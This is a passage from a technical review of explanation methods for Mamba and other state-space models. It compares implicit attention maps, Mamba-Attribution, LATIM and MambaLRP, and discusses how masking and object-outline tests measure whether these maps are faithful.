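The gradient with respect to an attention entry includes the source token's content $x_j$. The gradient at the output does not, and it has only one value per receiving token, so the formula is most naturally read as multiplying each whole row by one number. In the second layer of the rollout example, the last row gives the second patch 2.5 times the weight of the first. Choosing a different class to explain can rescale both weights or remove them, but it cannot change their ratio within that layer. The combined map can still change with the class, because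 different rows get different factors.

Using the gradient does not recover what averaging cancelled either. In the two-channel example, the class score has a gradient of 1 in one channel and −1 in the other. The average gradient and average weight are both zero, so Mamba-Attribution gives the token a score of zero. Multiplying the gradient, weight and content within each channel and then adding the results gives the correct score of 1.8.

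Ali and colleagues took the gradient at the block's output to include the effect of the gate. But a gradient covers only the steps after the point where it is taken, and the block's output comes after the gate. The gradient is therefore affected by the gates in later blocks but not by the block's own gate. Wolf and colleagues add the missing gate by replacing $\alpha$ with the whole-layer map and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged.

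When Ali and colleagues set negative values to zero, the overlap score with the object outlines was 54.2, compared with 48.7 when they kept the signs and 48.2 when they used absolute values. One likely reason is that each entry's sign already shows whether it counts for or against the class. If entries in two successive layers both count against it, multiplying them produces a positive score. However, with negative values set to zero, the map cannot show which patches counted against the class.

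This step also makes the calculation slower. Ali and colleagues list quadratic cost as a limitation of their methods, and suggest that future work exploit the linear structure of the recurrence. Rollout can already do so. To multiply a row $v$ by a channel's matrix, one can run the recurrence backwards,

$$s_j=C_jv_j+A_{j+1}s_{j+1},\qquad (v\alpha)_j=s_jB_j,$$

and average the results over channels, without computing a single entry of $\alpha$. Mamba-Attribution cannot use this shortcut, because it needs to know each averaged entry to decide whether it is negative.

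### Keeping the contribution as a vector

Pitorro and Treviso avoid averaging weights altogether. Their method, LATIM, calculates the token contribution vector $T_i(x_j)$, the part of the block's output at token $i$ that comes from token $j$. The convolution spreads token $j$ over its own position and the next few, so the method adds up its effect through each of them. With $c_{jp}$ for what token $j$ adds to the convolution at position $p$,

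$$v_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_{p}\alpha_{ip}\odot\mathrm{SiLU}(c_{jp}),\qquad T_i(x_j)=W_o\big(\hat z_i\odot v_{i\leftarrow j}\big).$$

Here $\alpha_{ip}$ holds one weight for each channel, and its diagonal entries include the direct shortcut that Ali and colleagues leave out. For Mamba-2, the method also applies the normalisation, holding the divisor fixed at its actual value.

In the two-channel example, the vector before the output projection is $(0.9,-0.9)$. Its entries don't cancel because they haven't been added together. Applying the output projection combines them as the model does. It also removes the problem of scale, since multiplying $C$ by ten and dividing $W_o$ by ten leaves $T_i(x_j)$ the same.

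A heat map still needs one number per pair of tokens, and Pitorro and Treviso compare three ways to get it. The simplest is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector. ALTI, a measure from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), looks at how much smaller the output becomes when the token's vector is subtracted:

$$\text{score}_{ij}\propto\big[\|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1\big]^+,$$

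where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The scores in each row add up to one. ALTI-Logit instead multiplies $T_i(x_j)$ by the output embedding of the predicted token, which gives the amount that the vector adds directly to that token's logit (its score before the final softmax).

Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors below, so that the output is $(3,1)$, and the predicted token's embedding is $(-0.2,\,1)$.

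| Token | Contribution vector | ℓ2 norm | ALTI | Direct effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $(4,\,0)$ | 4 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Second | $(-2,\,0)$ | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Third | $(1,\,1)$ | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first token contributes the longest vector but lowers the logit of the predicted token. ALTI gives the second token a score of zero because its vector points away from the layer's output, even though it raises the logit. Ranking the tokens by vector length, ALTI score or effect on the logit can therefore give three different orders from the same decomposition.

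The ℓ2 norm and ALTI describe one layer at a time. ALTI-Logit covers the whole model by adding the effects of all layers. Because each position in a higher layer contains a mixture of tokens, ALTI-Logit uses a rollout of the lower layers' contribution maps to divide each effect among the input tokens. It therefore relies on rollout's assumption that information mixes in fixed proportions.

### The error from the activation

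The decomposition is only approximate, because applying SiLU to each token's term separately gives parts that don't add up to SiLU of the sum.

Pitorro and Treviso measured the average difference between a layer's true output and the output of the decomposed version. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, it was 0.21 in the first third of the layers, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.57 in the last. They did not express these differences relative to the output's size, so the increase could partly reflect larger outputs in deeper layers.

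To remove the error, they trained the model further on about a billion tokens of educational web text while gradually phasing out the SiLU activation. They then fine-tuned it to translate German into English. As a control, they gave another copy the same extra training but kept SiLU. The alignment error rate measures how poorly a map matches reference pairs of German and English words, and COMET measures translation quality.

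| Activation after the convolution | COMET | Alignment error | Error by thirds of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 0.46 | 0 throughout |
| SiLU, extra training | 83.6 | 0.46 | 0.21, 0.43, 0.54 |
| SiLU, original model | 83.4 | 0.47 | 0.21, 0.45, 0.57 |
| ReLU | 82.8 | 0.51 | 0.35, 0.83, 1.07 |

Removing the activation lowered the COMET score by 0.3 points relative to the control, and the alignments were equally good. The approximation therefore seems to do little harm on this task, at least as measured by word alignment. The exact version also explains a different model from the original, so it is useful only to someone willing to retrain.

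Retraining may not be necessary. If we multiply each token's term by the sigmoid of the whole sum, as Wolf and colleagues do, the resulting terms add up exactly in any Mamba model. Putting this step into LATIM would give contribution vectors with no error. But that alone would not show that the method divides credit correctly among the tokens.

### What each method discards

The methods differ in whether they use the source token's content and in how they treat the sign and direction of its contribution.

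| Method | Source content | Sign | Direction | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba rollout | Ignored | Kept, but can cancel | Ignored | Product of averaged matrices |
| Mamba-Attribution | Ignored | Negative products removed | Ignored | Gradient and product of matrices |
| LATIM, ℓ2 norm | Included | Discarded | Discarded | Ignored |
| LATIM, ALTI | Included | Reductions only | Compared with the layer's output | Ignored |
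| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | Included | Kept | Compared with the predicted token | Direct effects, traced back by rollout |

Using the content is better for tracing what a token added. Attention sinks, for example, have large weights but add little because they have almost no content. But using the content can hide tokens that act by erasing. A full stop that clears the state but has little content may stand out in a rollout map and nearly vanish from a LATIM map. Rollout would highlight the full stop only because the large step size that clears the state also raises the token's own weight, and it would not show what the full stop erased.

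## What the maps look like in trained models and what they have been used for

Ali and colleagues also plotted individual matrices, without combining them into an explanation, for Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text collection. They chose layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up each model. The two sets of matrices looked alike, and in both models links between distant tokens became visible in the deeper layers.

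Wolf and colleagues repeated the comparison with the larger models Mamba-2.8B, RWKV-430M and RecurrentGemma-2B, which is built on Griffin. Long-range links again appeared in deeper layers. RWKV's matrices had distinct horizontal tiles, while Mamba's were more continuous. RWKV's gate may explain the tiles, because it scales whole rows and the layer has no query to vary the weights within a row. Mamba is gated too, but its convolution smooths the weights of neighbouring tokens.

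Measurements only partly confirm that long-range links increase with depth. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, found that layers 16 and 17 of a 24-layer Mamba-130M had the longest reach, while the other layers worked mostly locally.

### How the display creates a resemblance

Ali and colleagues plotted the transformer's weights after the softmax. For Mamba, they took absolute values and applied min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. Applied to the three-token matrix from the earlier example, this gives

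$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&2&0\\0.8&3.2&-2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.31&0&0\\0.16&0.63&0\\0.25&1&0.63\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second and third tokens' weights on themselves now look the same, although one is 2 and the other is −2. Dividing the original matrix by a thousand would produce the same picture, so a layer that contributes almost nothing to the output can look as active as one that dominates it. Ali and colleagues warn that some columns that look diffuse in their figure have little activity in practice.

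The scaling is a reasonable way to make a figure readable, since the size of Mamba's weights is partly arbitrary. But taking absolute values removes the negative weights, which are one of the main differences from softmax attention. The causal mask makes both kinds of matrix triangular in any case.

A map of a short text can also show a link from the first token to the last even in a layer that would lose the first token in a long document. If a number in the state retains 98% of its content at each step, 28% remains after 63 steps, but practically nothing after 2,000. Ali and colleagues plotted the first 64 tokens, and Wolf and colleagues used a 32-token prompt.

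The models look less alike when compared by how many tokens hold most of the importance. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* measured what share of video tokens it takes to make up 80% of the total importance score in a layer. The average was 10.9% in a transformer and 30.6% in a hybrid of Mamba and attention. Within the hybrid, the attention layers also concentrated their scores on fewer tokens than the Mamba layers did. These scores leave out Mamba's decay, so they compare how the layers match content, not their complete weights.

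### Token vectors that stay distinct

In deep transformers, the vectors that layers produce for different tokens tend to become more alike, which researchers call oversmoothing. Ali and colleagues measured this in the small versions of two image models, Vision Mamba and the transformer DeiT. They computed the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens, which is 1 if every vector points the same way, and averaged it over the ImageNet validation set. At every relative depth, the vectors were less alike in Vision Mamba.

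They attribute the difference to the softmax, which makes each attention output a weighted average. Repeated averaging pulls values together. For example, if two tokens have values 0 and 1, and each gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, their values become 0.25 and 0.75 after one layer and 0.375 and 0.625 after two. Mamba's layers have no softmax, so their outputs don't have to be weighted averages.

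This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the softmax, because the Mamba model had 24 layers and the transformer had 12, and their blocks differ in other ways. The finding also provides little evidence about whether the maps are accurate. Less blending would make it safer to treat a position in an upper layer as representing its original patch, but dissimilarity between patches does not show that each position kept its own content, since two patches could exchange all their content and remain just as dissimilar.

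### Hints for prompts

Practical uses offer indirect evidence, and how much they offer depends on what the map has to get right. In 2024, Wolf and colleagues used implicit attention in AMPLIFY, a prompting method by Krishna and colleagues. AMPLIFY applies an explanation method to a small proxy model, picks the words that it ranks highest, and adds them as hints to the examples in a larger model's prompt. With Mamba-790M as the proxy, the accuracies in per cent were:

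| Task | Model | No hints | S6-only map | Whole-layer map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks | 1.3B | 44.54 | 53.11 | 56.15 |
| Snarks | 2.8B | 48.75 | 58.10 | 60.02 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.3B | 52.15 | 53.55 | 54.72 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.8B | 53.11 | 56.10 | 56.08 |
| Formal Fallacies | 1.3B | 40.13 | 44.28 | 45.22 |
| Formal Fallacies | 2.8B | 44.67 | 47.80 | 47.86 |

The hints helped in every case, by an average of 6.1 points with the whole-layer map. (Wolf and colleagues report 9.8%, which doesn't match their table in either absolute or relative terms.) The whole-layer map beat the S6-only map by an average of 1.2 points, with the largest difference for the smaller model on Snarks.

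That result is weaker than it looks. In Snarks, the model must pick which of two similar sentences is sarcastic, so guessing gives 50%, and the smaller model began below that. The test has fewer than 200 questions, so the three-point difference between the two maps is about six questions at most. On Formal Fallacies, where the model must judge whether an argument is valid or invalid, every score stayed below 50%.

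The method also doesn't require a faithful map. The words come from an explanation of the 790M model, but a different model answers the question, so a list of relevant words could help even if the 790M model hadn't used them. Adding random words instead, or words chosen by a simple keyword method, would show how much of the gain depends on the explanation.

### Outlines for training segmentation models

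Outlining objects by hand is expensive, so some researchers train segmentation models from labels that only name the objects in a picture. They train a classifier on these labels, compute a heat map for each class, and use the highlighted regions as approximate outlines, called pseudo-labels. Wolf and colleagues tried this with Mamba-Attribution and their whole-layer map on Pascal VOC 2012, a standard set of labelled photographs.

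The pseudo-labels reached a mean intersection over union of 52.11%. Class activation maps, an established kind of heat map, reached 35.99% with a DeiT model fine-tuned in the same way. ToCo, a method designed for this task with extra training objectives, reached 61.10%. The Mamba maps did much better than class activation maps on aeroplanes (77.33% against 17.53%) but much worse on dogs (20.76% against 55.27%).

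The comparison changes both the model and the explanation method, so it cannot show that implicit attention caused the gain. A map can also outline an object well without being faithful to what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and make a poor pseudo-label for the boat.

### Protein interfaces

The same distinction matters when a heat map accompanies a scientific prediction. In *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) trained a Vision Mamba model to judge whether two proteins would bind in a proposed arrangement. The model receives images of properties such as charge and hydropathy (how strongly a surface repels or attracts water). On the Dockground benchmark, its top-ranked arrangement was acceptable in 32% of cases, compared with 15% for its predecessor,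 PIsToN, which used a vision transformer. On the BM5 benchmark, the share fell from 66% to 64%.

These scores don't evaluate the implicit attention maps, because the ranking doesn't use them. Shirali and Narasimhan use the maps only to explain predictions, and illustrate them with one pair of identical protein chains. Both PUMBA and PIsToN gave most attention to hydropathy for this pair, and the highlighted parts of the protein were mostly water-repelling. Shirali and Narasimhan conclude that this confirms that the model's attention is correct.

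The map is plausible, but surfaces where identical chains meet are often water-repelling, so many other selections of pixels might have looked equally sensible. The position of the classification token may also influence the map, since patches near the token tend to get more weight in Vision Mamba. The printed threshold for highlighting a pixel is a z-score of at least −1.96, which about 97% of normally distributed values would pass. The minus sign is probably a mistake, but any claim about which pixels stand out depends on the threshold. Altering the highlighted regions and measuring the change in the score would test the explanation directly.

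### Choosing video tokens

The token selection in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* worked better with the content match than with the exact weight, so its success doesn't require a faithful map. The Mamba scores also added little. Choosing tokens with the six attention layers alone gave an average accuracy of 61.70% without retraining, and adding the Mamba scores raised it to 61.98%. After retraining with fewer tokens, the accuracies were 63.27% and 63.34%.

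Overall, the method still processed the input roughly four times faster, with accuracy close to the original 61.97%. One reason may be that the selected tokens had already absorbed information from the others before those were discarded. The researchers ran the hybrid once with all tokens and once with only the selected ones from the start, then compared the vectors of the selected tokens. With 256 frames and a token budget equal to 32 frames, the vectors differed by an angle of 45.2° at 41% of the model's depth, compared with 22.2° in a transformer. This suggests that the selected tokens absorbed more from the others in the hybrid than in the transformer.

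### Diagnosing failure on long texts

In DeciMamba, Ben-Kish and colleagues used the maps to investigate why Mamba fails on texts much longer than those it was trained on. They fine-tuned Mamba-130M to find a five-digit code hidden in 2,000 tokens of text, then plotted the implicit attention matrix of layer 17 at 2,000 and 16,000 tokens. The matrix was dense at 2,000 tokens, but at 16,000 the weights faded towards the bottom rows, so content from the beginning of the text no longer reached the end through this layer.

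To measure this, they calculated how far back the last token's weights reach on average:

$$\text{mean distance}=\sum_{j\le L}\frac{|\alpha_{Lj}|}{\sum_{k\le L}|\alpha_{Lk}|}\,(L-j).$$

For the last row of the three-token matrix, the absolute weights are 0.8, 3.2 and 2, and the distances are 2, 1 and 0, so the weighted mean distance is 0.8 tokens. In small Mamba models trained on texts of various lengths, this distance grew much more slowly than the input length, so the models used a smaller share of longer texts.

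Ben-Kish and colleagues trace the failure to the sum of the step sizes, which determines how much earlier content decays. If 14,000 filler tokens each have a step size of 0.001, they add 14 to the sum, and with $A=-1$ less than a millionth of the earlier content survives. In selected layers, DeciMamba therefore removes the tokens with the smallest step sizes before the recurrence. With this change, the model could find the code in texts of up to 128,000 tokens instead of 16,000. In a separate test, models trained to pick the relevant document from 11 had to pick from 100. Accuracy was 37.0% with DeciMamba and 5.7% without it.

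The diagnosis requires the matrix to accurately show how content moves through a layer, and the success of the repair supports the diagnosis. But the repair relies little on the maps. It ranks tokens by step size and uses the mean distance only to choose layers. In the code-finding task, the best results came from starting at layer 12, well before the layers with the longest reach. Removing tokens also shortens the input, so it could help even if decay were not the main problem.

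Later work refined this diagnosis and proposed competing ones. *LongMamba* (2025) found that some channels cover only a short stretch of text, while others cover the whole training length but fail at 16,000 tokens. Averaging over channels would hide this difference. *Sessa* (2026) points out that Mamba does not always forget exponentially, because a layer can preserve its state for as long as it keeps the step sizes near zero. Other researchers attribute the failure to states of unusual size, states the model never encountered in training, or a state so large that the model never learned to forget. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) reviews these explanations and concludes that the causes remain unclear.

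### From maps to mechanisms

Researchers have since used the attention view to design and analyse models as well as to draw heat maps. *Differential Mamba* (2025) adapts a transformer technique that subtracts one attention map from another to cancel noise. It applies the subtraction to entire Mamba blocks, a choice motivated by the whole-layer map. Such a design succeeds if the resulting model performs well, which doesn't test whether the map explains individual predictions.

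Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, used the unrolled recurrence to work out how Mamba recalls facts from its input. The model reads pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7, and must answer 3 when it later sees B. They studied a one-layer version without gates, activations or decay. In their proposed mechanism, the convolution combines each token with the one before it, so that the layer stores the 3 under the key B. For a query $x_t$, with every token as a separate unit vector, the output is

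$$y_t=\sum_{\tau\le t}x_\tau\,\langle x_{\tau-1},x_t\rangle.$$

The inner product is 1 where the previous token matches the query and 0 elsewhere, so the sum returns the 3. This use requires an accurate account of the computation. Koren and colleagues tested their account on trained models. The learned weights had almost exactly the predicted structure, and recall failed completely when they removed the convolution.

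As in the counting example, a token can determine the answer here without receiving any weight. All of the weight falls on the 3, but replacing the B before it with another letter would remove the match.

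## Tests that mask the input or compare with object outlines

Masking tests remove parts of the input in order of claimed relevance and measure how quickly the prediction changes. They give more direct evidence of faithfulness than better prompts or faster video processing do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists masking the input as one of several ways to measure faithfulness, which are not equivalent. Another is to check whether the contributions add up to the model's output, which some methods guarantee by design. An implicit attention matrix also guarantees this for its own layer, so masking can provide evidence beyond what follows from the algebra.

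### Masking ImageNet photographs

Ali and colleagues rank each photograph's pixels by heat-map score and black them out step by step. At each step they measure top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. They score the heat maps by the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels masked. A good heat map gives a small area when the most relevant pixels are masked first and a large area when the least relevant are masked first.

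Suppose masking the most relevant 10%, 50% and 90% of the pixels reduces accuracy to 60%, 20% and 5%. The area under the accuracy curve is then $0.4\times40+0.4\times12.5=21$. If masking the least relevant pixels first gives 78%, 70% and 40%, the area is 51.6, and the difference is 30.6. A random ranking would give a difference of about zero. Because the masks accumulate, the test can also detect parts that substitute for each other. For example, if either wheel is enough to recognise a bicycle, the prediction changes only once both are masked.

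Wolf and colleagues repeated the test with the whole-layer map. In this table, "raw attention" is an average over layers without rollout, and the transformer is a DeiT model.

| Method | Map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | S6-only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 |
| | Whole-layer | 13.3 | 47.7 | 34.4 |
| | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
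| Rollout | S6-only | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 |
| | Whole-layer | 12.8 | 50.0 | 37.2 |
| | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Attribution | S6-only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 |
| | Whole-layer | 11.4 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 |

The whole-layer map beat the S6-only map with every method and in both orders. This comparison is the most informative in the table because both maps explain the same kind of model and differ only in how they rank the pixels.

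Attribution differs from rollout by adding class gradients, which widened the transformer's difference by almost 10 points. They did not widen the difference for the S6-only map, where both areas fell by about 2 points. This is probably because the gradient in Mamba-Attribution can only rescale whole rows of a layer's matrix, while the transformer method has a separate gradient for each entry.

### Comparing different models

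With the S6-only map, Mamba's areas were lower than the transformer's in five of the six comparisons, including all three in which a high area is better. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches and propose blurring the patches instead.

The later results weaken this explanation. With the whole-layer map, the attribution method's area when the least relevant pixels are masked first rose from 39.6 to 51.3, above the transformer's 48.1. A better ranking could not have produced this rise if Mamba failed whenever it saw black patches. Much of the earlier loss must have come from masking pixels that the S6-only map wrongly ranked as unimportant. Mamba could still be somewhat more sensitive to black patches than the transformer, and neither group ran the test with blurring.

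Ali and colleagues also warn against using these scores to decide which model is more explainable. A model that copes well with missing patches will have large areas in both orders, whichever map ranked the patches, while one that relies on a few small regions can show a large difference because its predictions are easy to disrupt. Wolf and colleagues nevertheless present their lead over the transformer (a difference of 40.0 against 32.7) as a success for their method, though it may partly reflect how the two models recognise objects.

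The test is also limited within a single model because it uses only the order of the scores, so a map could do well while being badly wrong about how much each patch contributes. An advantage of the test is that the model runs again on every masked image and computes new decay, write and read coefficients. This means the test compares a map made with frozen coefficients against what happens when they change.

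### Matching the outline of an object

Both groups also compared their heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs. The mean intersection over union, in per cent, was:

| Method | S6-only map | Whole-layer map | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.09 | 47.28 | 36.94 |
| Rollout | 51.51 | 58.48 | 47.85 |
| Attribution | 54.24 | 62.51 | 60.63 |

The whole-layer map again does better, and the component ablation showed that most of its gain depends on including the convolution. But an outline records where a person sees the object, independently of the model, so agreement with it measures how plausible the map is to people.

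*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that explains a prediction by passing relevance backwards from the output. For one ImageNet photograph, the method highlighted a watermark in Chinese that was influencing the model's prediction. Including the watermark would lower a map's score in the outline test, even though the map would be correctly showing something that influenced the prediction.

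The two kinds of test can also disagree in aggregate about how much a change improves the maps. With raw attention, replacing the S6-only map with the whole-layer map doubled the difference in the masking test, from 16.8 to 34.4. In the outline test, the share of correctly classified pixels rose only from 67.64% to 67.66%, and the overlap rose by only 2.2 points.

Comparing maps with human gaze has the same problem. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) used the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues to explain a Vision Mamba model and compared the resulting maps with eye-tracking data. The maps matched gaze well on medical images but diverged from it on natural ones. The results also depended on the measure, because a map could cover almost exactly the same area as human gaze while its intensities had almost no correlation with it.

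### Film reviews and science questions

For text, Ali and colleagues use two versions of the masking test. The activation test replaces every word with an "unknown" marker, then restores the words from most to least relevant. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. The pruning test starts with the full text, replaces the least relevant words first, and measures how far the model's logits move from their original values, so a smaller area is better.

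On IMDB film reviews, the S6-only map for Mamba-130M did about as well as the corresponding transformer method did for BERT, and sometimes better. Ali and colleagues plotted the two models separately because they differ in the scale of their logits and in how they respond to random changes in the text. Wolf and colleagues then found that the whole-layer map beat the S6-only map in both tests on IMDB. They published these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

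The same experiment includes the only masking test of an RWKV model in either paper. Wolf and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those for Mamba and BERT. This is weak evidence because there was no earlier attention map for RWKV to compare with, and comparable scores on different models don't show that the explanations are equally good. The model they link to is also a version of RWKV-2, which is older than the RWKV-4 layer in their derivation.

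Wolf and colleagues also tested two pretrained Mamba models, with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The caption of their results table gives lower as better for activation and higher as better for pruning, but an arrow in the activation column points up. If the caption were right, the whole-layer map would have lost every comparison:

| Test | S6-only map | Whole-layer map | Better direction by definition |
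|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, first model | 0.915 | 0.934 | Higher |
| Activation, second model | 0.918 | 0.939 | Higher |
| Pruning, first model | 1.765 | 1.588 | Lower |
| Pruning, second model | 1.239 | 1.082 | Lower |

By definition, restoring the most important words first in the activation test should raise the probability of the right answer, and replacing unimportant words in the pruning test should leave the logits nearly unchanged. So the arrow is correct and the caption gives the wrong direction for both tests, perhaps because it follows the caption of the image test. The whole-layer map did better in all four comparisons, by about 2% in activation and by 10% and 13% in pruning.

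The activation scores also leave little room for improvement. If they are areas under a curve of probabilities, as in Ali and colleagues' definition, the maximum is 1. A score of 0.92 would mean that the correct answer was already very probable when most of the words were missing.

### What replaces the masked parts

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out looks unlike the training data, so a drop in accuracy could come from the lost information or from the strangeness of the picture. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 explanation methods on an ordinary image classifier, replacing the masked pixels with black, average colours, noise and other options. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, the ranking changed with the replacement. The same happened with a vision transformer.

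Even in a linear model, the way inputs are perturbed can change which one seems more important. Suppose a model computes $3a+b$, with $a=0.1$ and $b=1$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 0.3 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 1, so $b$ seems more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 to one input at a time changes the output by an average of 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, so $a$ seems more important. Both results are correct, because zeroing an input measures how much its current value contributes to the output, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that input.

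Starting from a fully masked image and restoring pixels gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score in this version came from images far outside the training distribution. The activation tests on text also start from fully masked inputs and may have the same weakness. None of the standard replacements for masked pixels both removed information well and kept the images realistic. With most of them, the classifier still confidently predicted a class for an image that contained only the replacement.

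Mamba still processes a blacked-out patch as a token and computes a step size for it. If black patches get large step sizes, they will erase information from earlier patches that the test has not masked. The drop in accuracy then depends on how the model processes black patches as well as on what they cover.

Picard and colleagues found their unstable rankings while comparing explanations on the same model, with the same replacement. Restricting comparisons to these conditions, which is the usual reply, therefore removes the differences between models but doesn't guarantee stable rankings. In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed combining the two orders by subtracting one area from the other. Picard and colleagues tried this with more methods and more replacements, and the rankings still were not fully stable.

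Despite these objections, the whole-layer map probably does have an advantage over the S6-only map. The advantage is large on ImageNet and appears again on text, where masking uses an "unknown" marker instead of a black patch. Smoothing may explain part of the ImageNet result. A smoother map masks connected regions, which hides an object more thoroughly than masking scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels contain similar information. This explanation is less convincing for film reviews, where a word can rarely be predicted from the one before it.

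### Relevance propagation does better

MambaLRP, which doesn't build a map for each layer, poses the strongest challenge to the attention-based maps. Like Chefer and colleagues' method for transformers, it passes relevance back from the predicted class. It starts with the class's logit and aims to keep total relevance the same from layer to layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues implement this by multiplying each input by its gradient and treating certain quantities as constants when they compute the gradient.

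MambaLRP treats several quantities as constants, including the sigmoid inside SiLU and the decay, write and read coefficients. The whole-layer map freezes the same quantities. Unlike the attention-based methods, MambaLRP does not average over channels. It also includes each token's content, keeps the signs of the contributions and follows them through the output projections to the class score.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with Mamba rollout and Mamba-Attribution, both using the S6-only map. They tracked the logit of the predicted class as parts of the input were masked, which reveals changes too small to alter the model's first choice. Their score is the area under the logit curve when the least relevant parts are masked first, minus the area when the most relevant parts are masked first. The language tasks in this table are classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and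 identifying a person's medical occupation from a short biography.

| Method | Reviews, 130M | Reviews, 2.8B | Biographies, 130M | Biographies, 2.8B | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Mamba rollout | 0.66 | 0.45 | 2.23 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 1.19 | 0.34 | 3.13 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
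| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 1.16 | 3.91 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

MambaLRP was best in all 13 combinations of model and dataset tested. The attention-based maps were far better than a random order, and Mamba-Attribution beat integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input, in 12 of the 13. So the maps contain real information about what the model used, though less than MambaLRP extracts from the same model. MambaLRP was also faster, taking 0.43 seconds per biography on Mamba-130M without optimised code, compared with 2.67 for Mamba-Attribution.

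Some details of the comparison could favour MambaLRP. For the language models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own version of the attention-based methods because no code was available. They also replaced masked pixels with zeros, which Picard and colleagues proved favours gradient-times-input methods in linear models. But plain gradient times input scored −0.02 on ImageNet, so using zeros doesn't guarantee a good result. Tuning the adjustable setting in the rule for convolutions cannot explain the lead, because even the worst combination they tried scored 4.20 on ImageNet.

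### What the ablations suggest about frozen coefficients

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed their three modifications one at a time. Freezing the decay, write and read coefficients was by far the most important. When they let gradients flow through these coefficients instead, the score fell from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 0.14 on ImageNet.

The ablation shows that freezing the coefficients works better than including them through gradient times input, but not that they are irrelevant to explanation. Suppose a token's write coefficient is proportional to the token itself, so that the output is $bx^2$. The gradient times the input is then $2bx^2$, twice the true output, while holding the coefficient fixed gives the right total. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so multiplying it by the whole input is a poor way to estimate what happens when the token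 disappears.

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) includes them differently, by comparing the original run with a run on a reference image. It did at least as well as MambaLRP on the image model VMamba, but whether it was clearly better depended on how the masked pixels were replaced.

The whole-layer map gives the recurrence all the credit for a gated output, while MambaLRP gives half to the gate. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave the recurrence all the credit in an ablation, the score fell from 1.98 to 1.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 3.59 on ImageNet. Using SiLU's actual slope instead of the sigmoid lowered the scores by only 0.04 and 0.10, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that the activation had little effect on their map.

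The most useful comparison would put the whole-layer map and MambaLRP in the same test. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite the whole-layer map but evaluate the S6-only version instead, and Kakati and Puhan include no attention-based maps among their baselines. *Less is More* (2025) explains predictions by searching for small informative parts of an image. It also covers Vision Mamba, but its examples for that model use HSIC-Attribution for comparison.

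On ImageNet, the whole-layer map's difference for attribution was 74% larger than the S6-only map's, and MambaLRP's was 76% larger. These figures don't establish that the two methods are equally good, because the tests differed. Wolf and colleagues masked with black pixels and measured accuracy, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues masked with zeros and measured logits. The zeros probably correspond to an average colour in their normalised images.

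## Tests on tasks where the right token is known

The result of a masking test depends partly on what replaces the masked tokens. Some tasks avoid this problem because there is little doubt about which earlier token the model needs. To copy a string, for example, a model must get each letter from one particular position, so a heat map should highlight that position. Pitorro and Treviso used tasks like this to test LATIM, their method for calculating each token's contribution to a layer's output. They compared it with MambaLRP and with two methods by Ali and colleagues, the channel-averaged S6-only map and Mamba-Attribution.

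### Copying a string

Pitorro and Treviso trained Mamba and Mamba-2 models with 13 million parameters to read a string of 50 tokens and a separator, then repeat the string. In a map with copied tokens as rows and source tokens as columns, the links between each copied token and its source should form a diagonal line. They counted the main diagonal and the diagonals on either side of it as correct, and measured how highly each method ranked those cells.

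AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct cell scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision takes, for each correct cell, the share of correct cells among those ranked at or above it, and averages these shares. It depends more than AUC on the top of the ranking. Recall at K is the share of correct cells that appear among the K highest scores.

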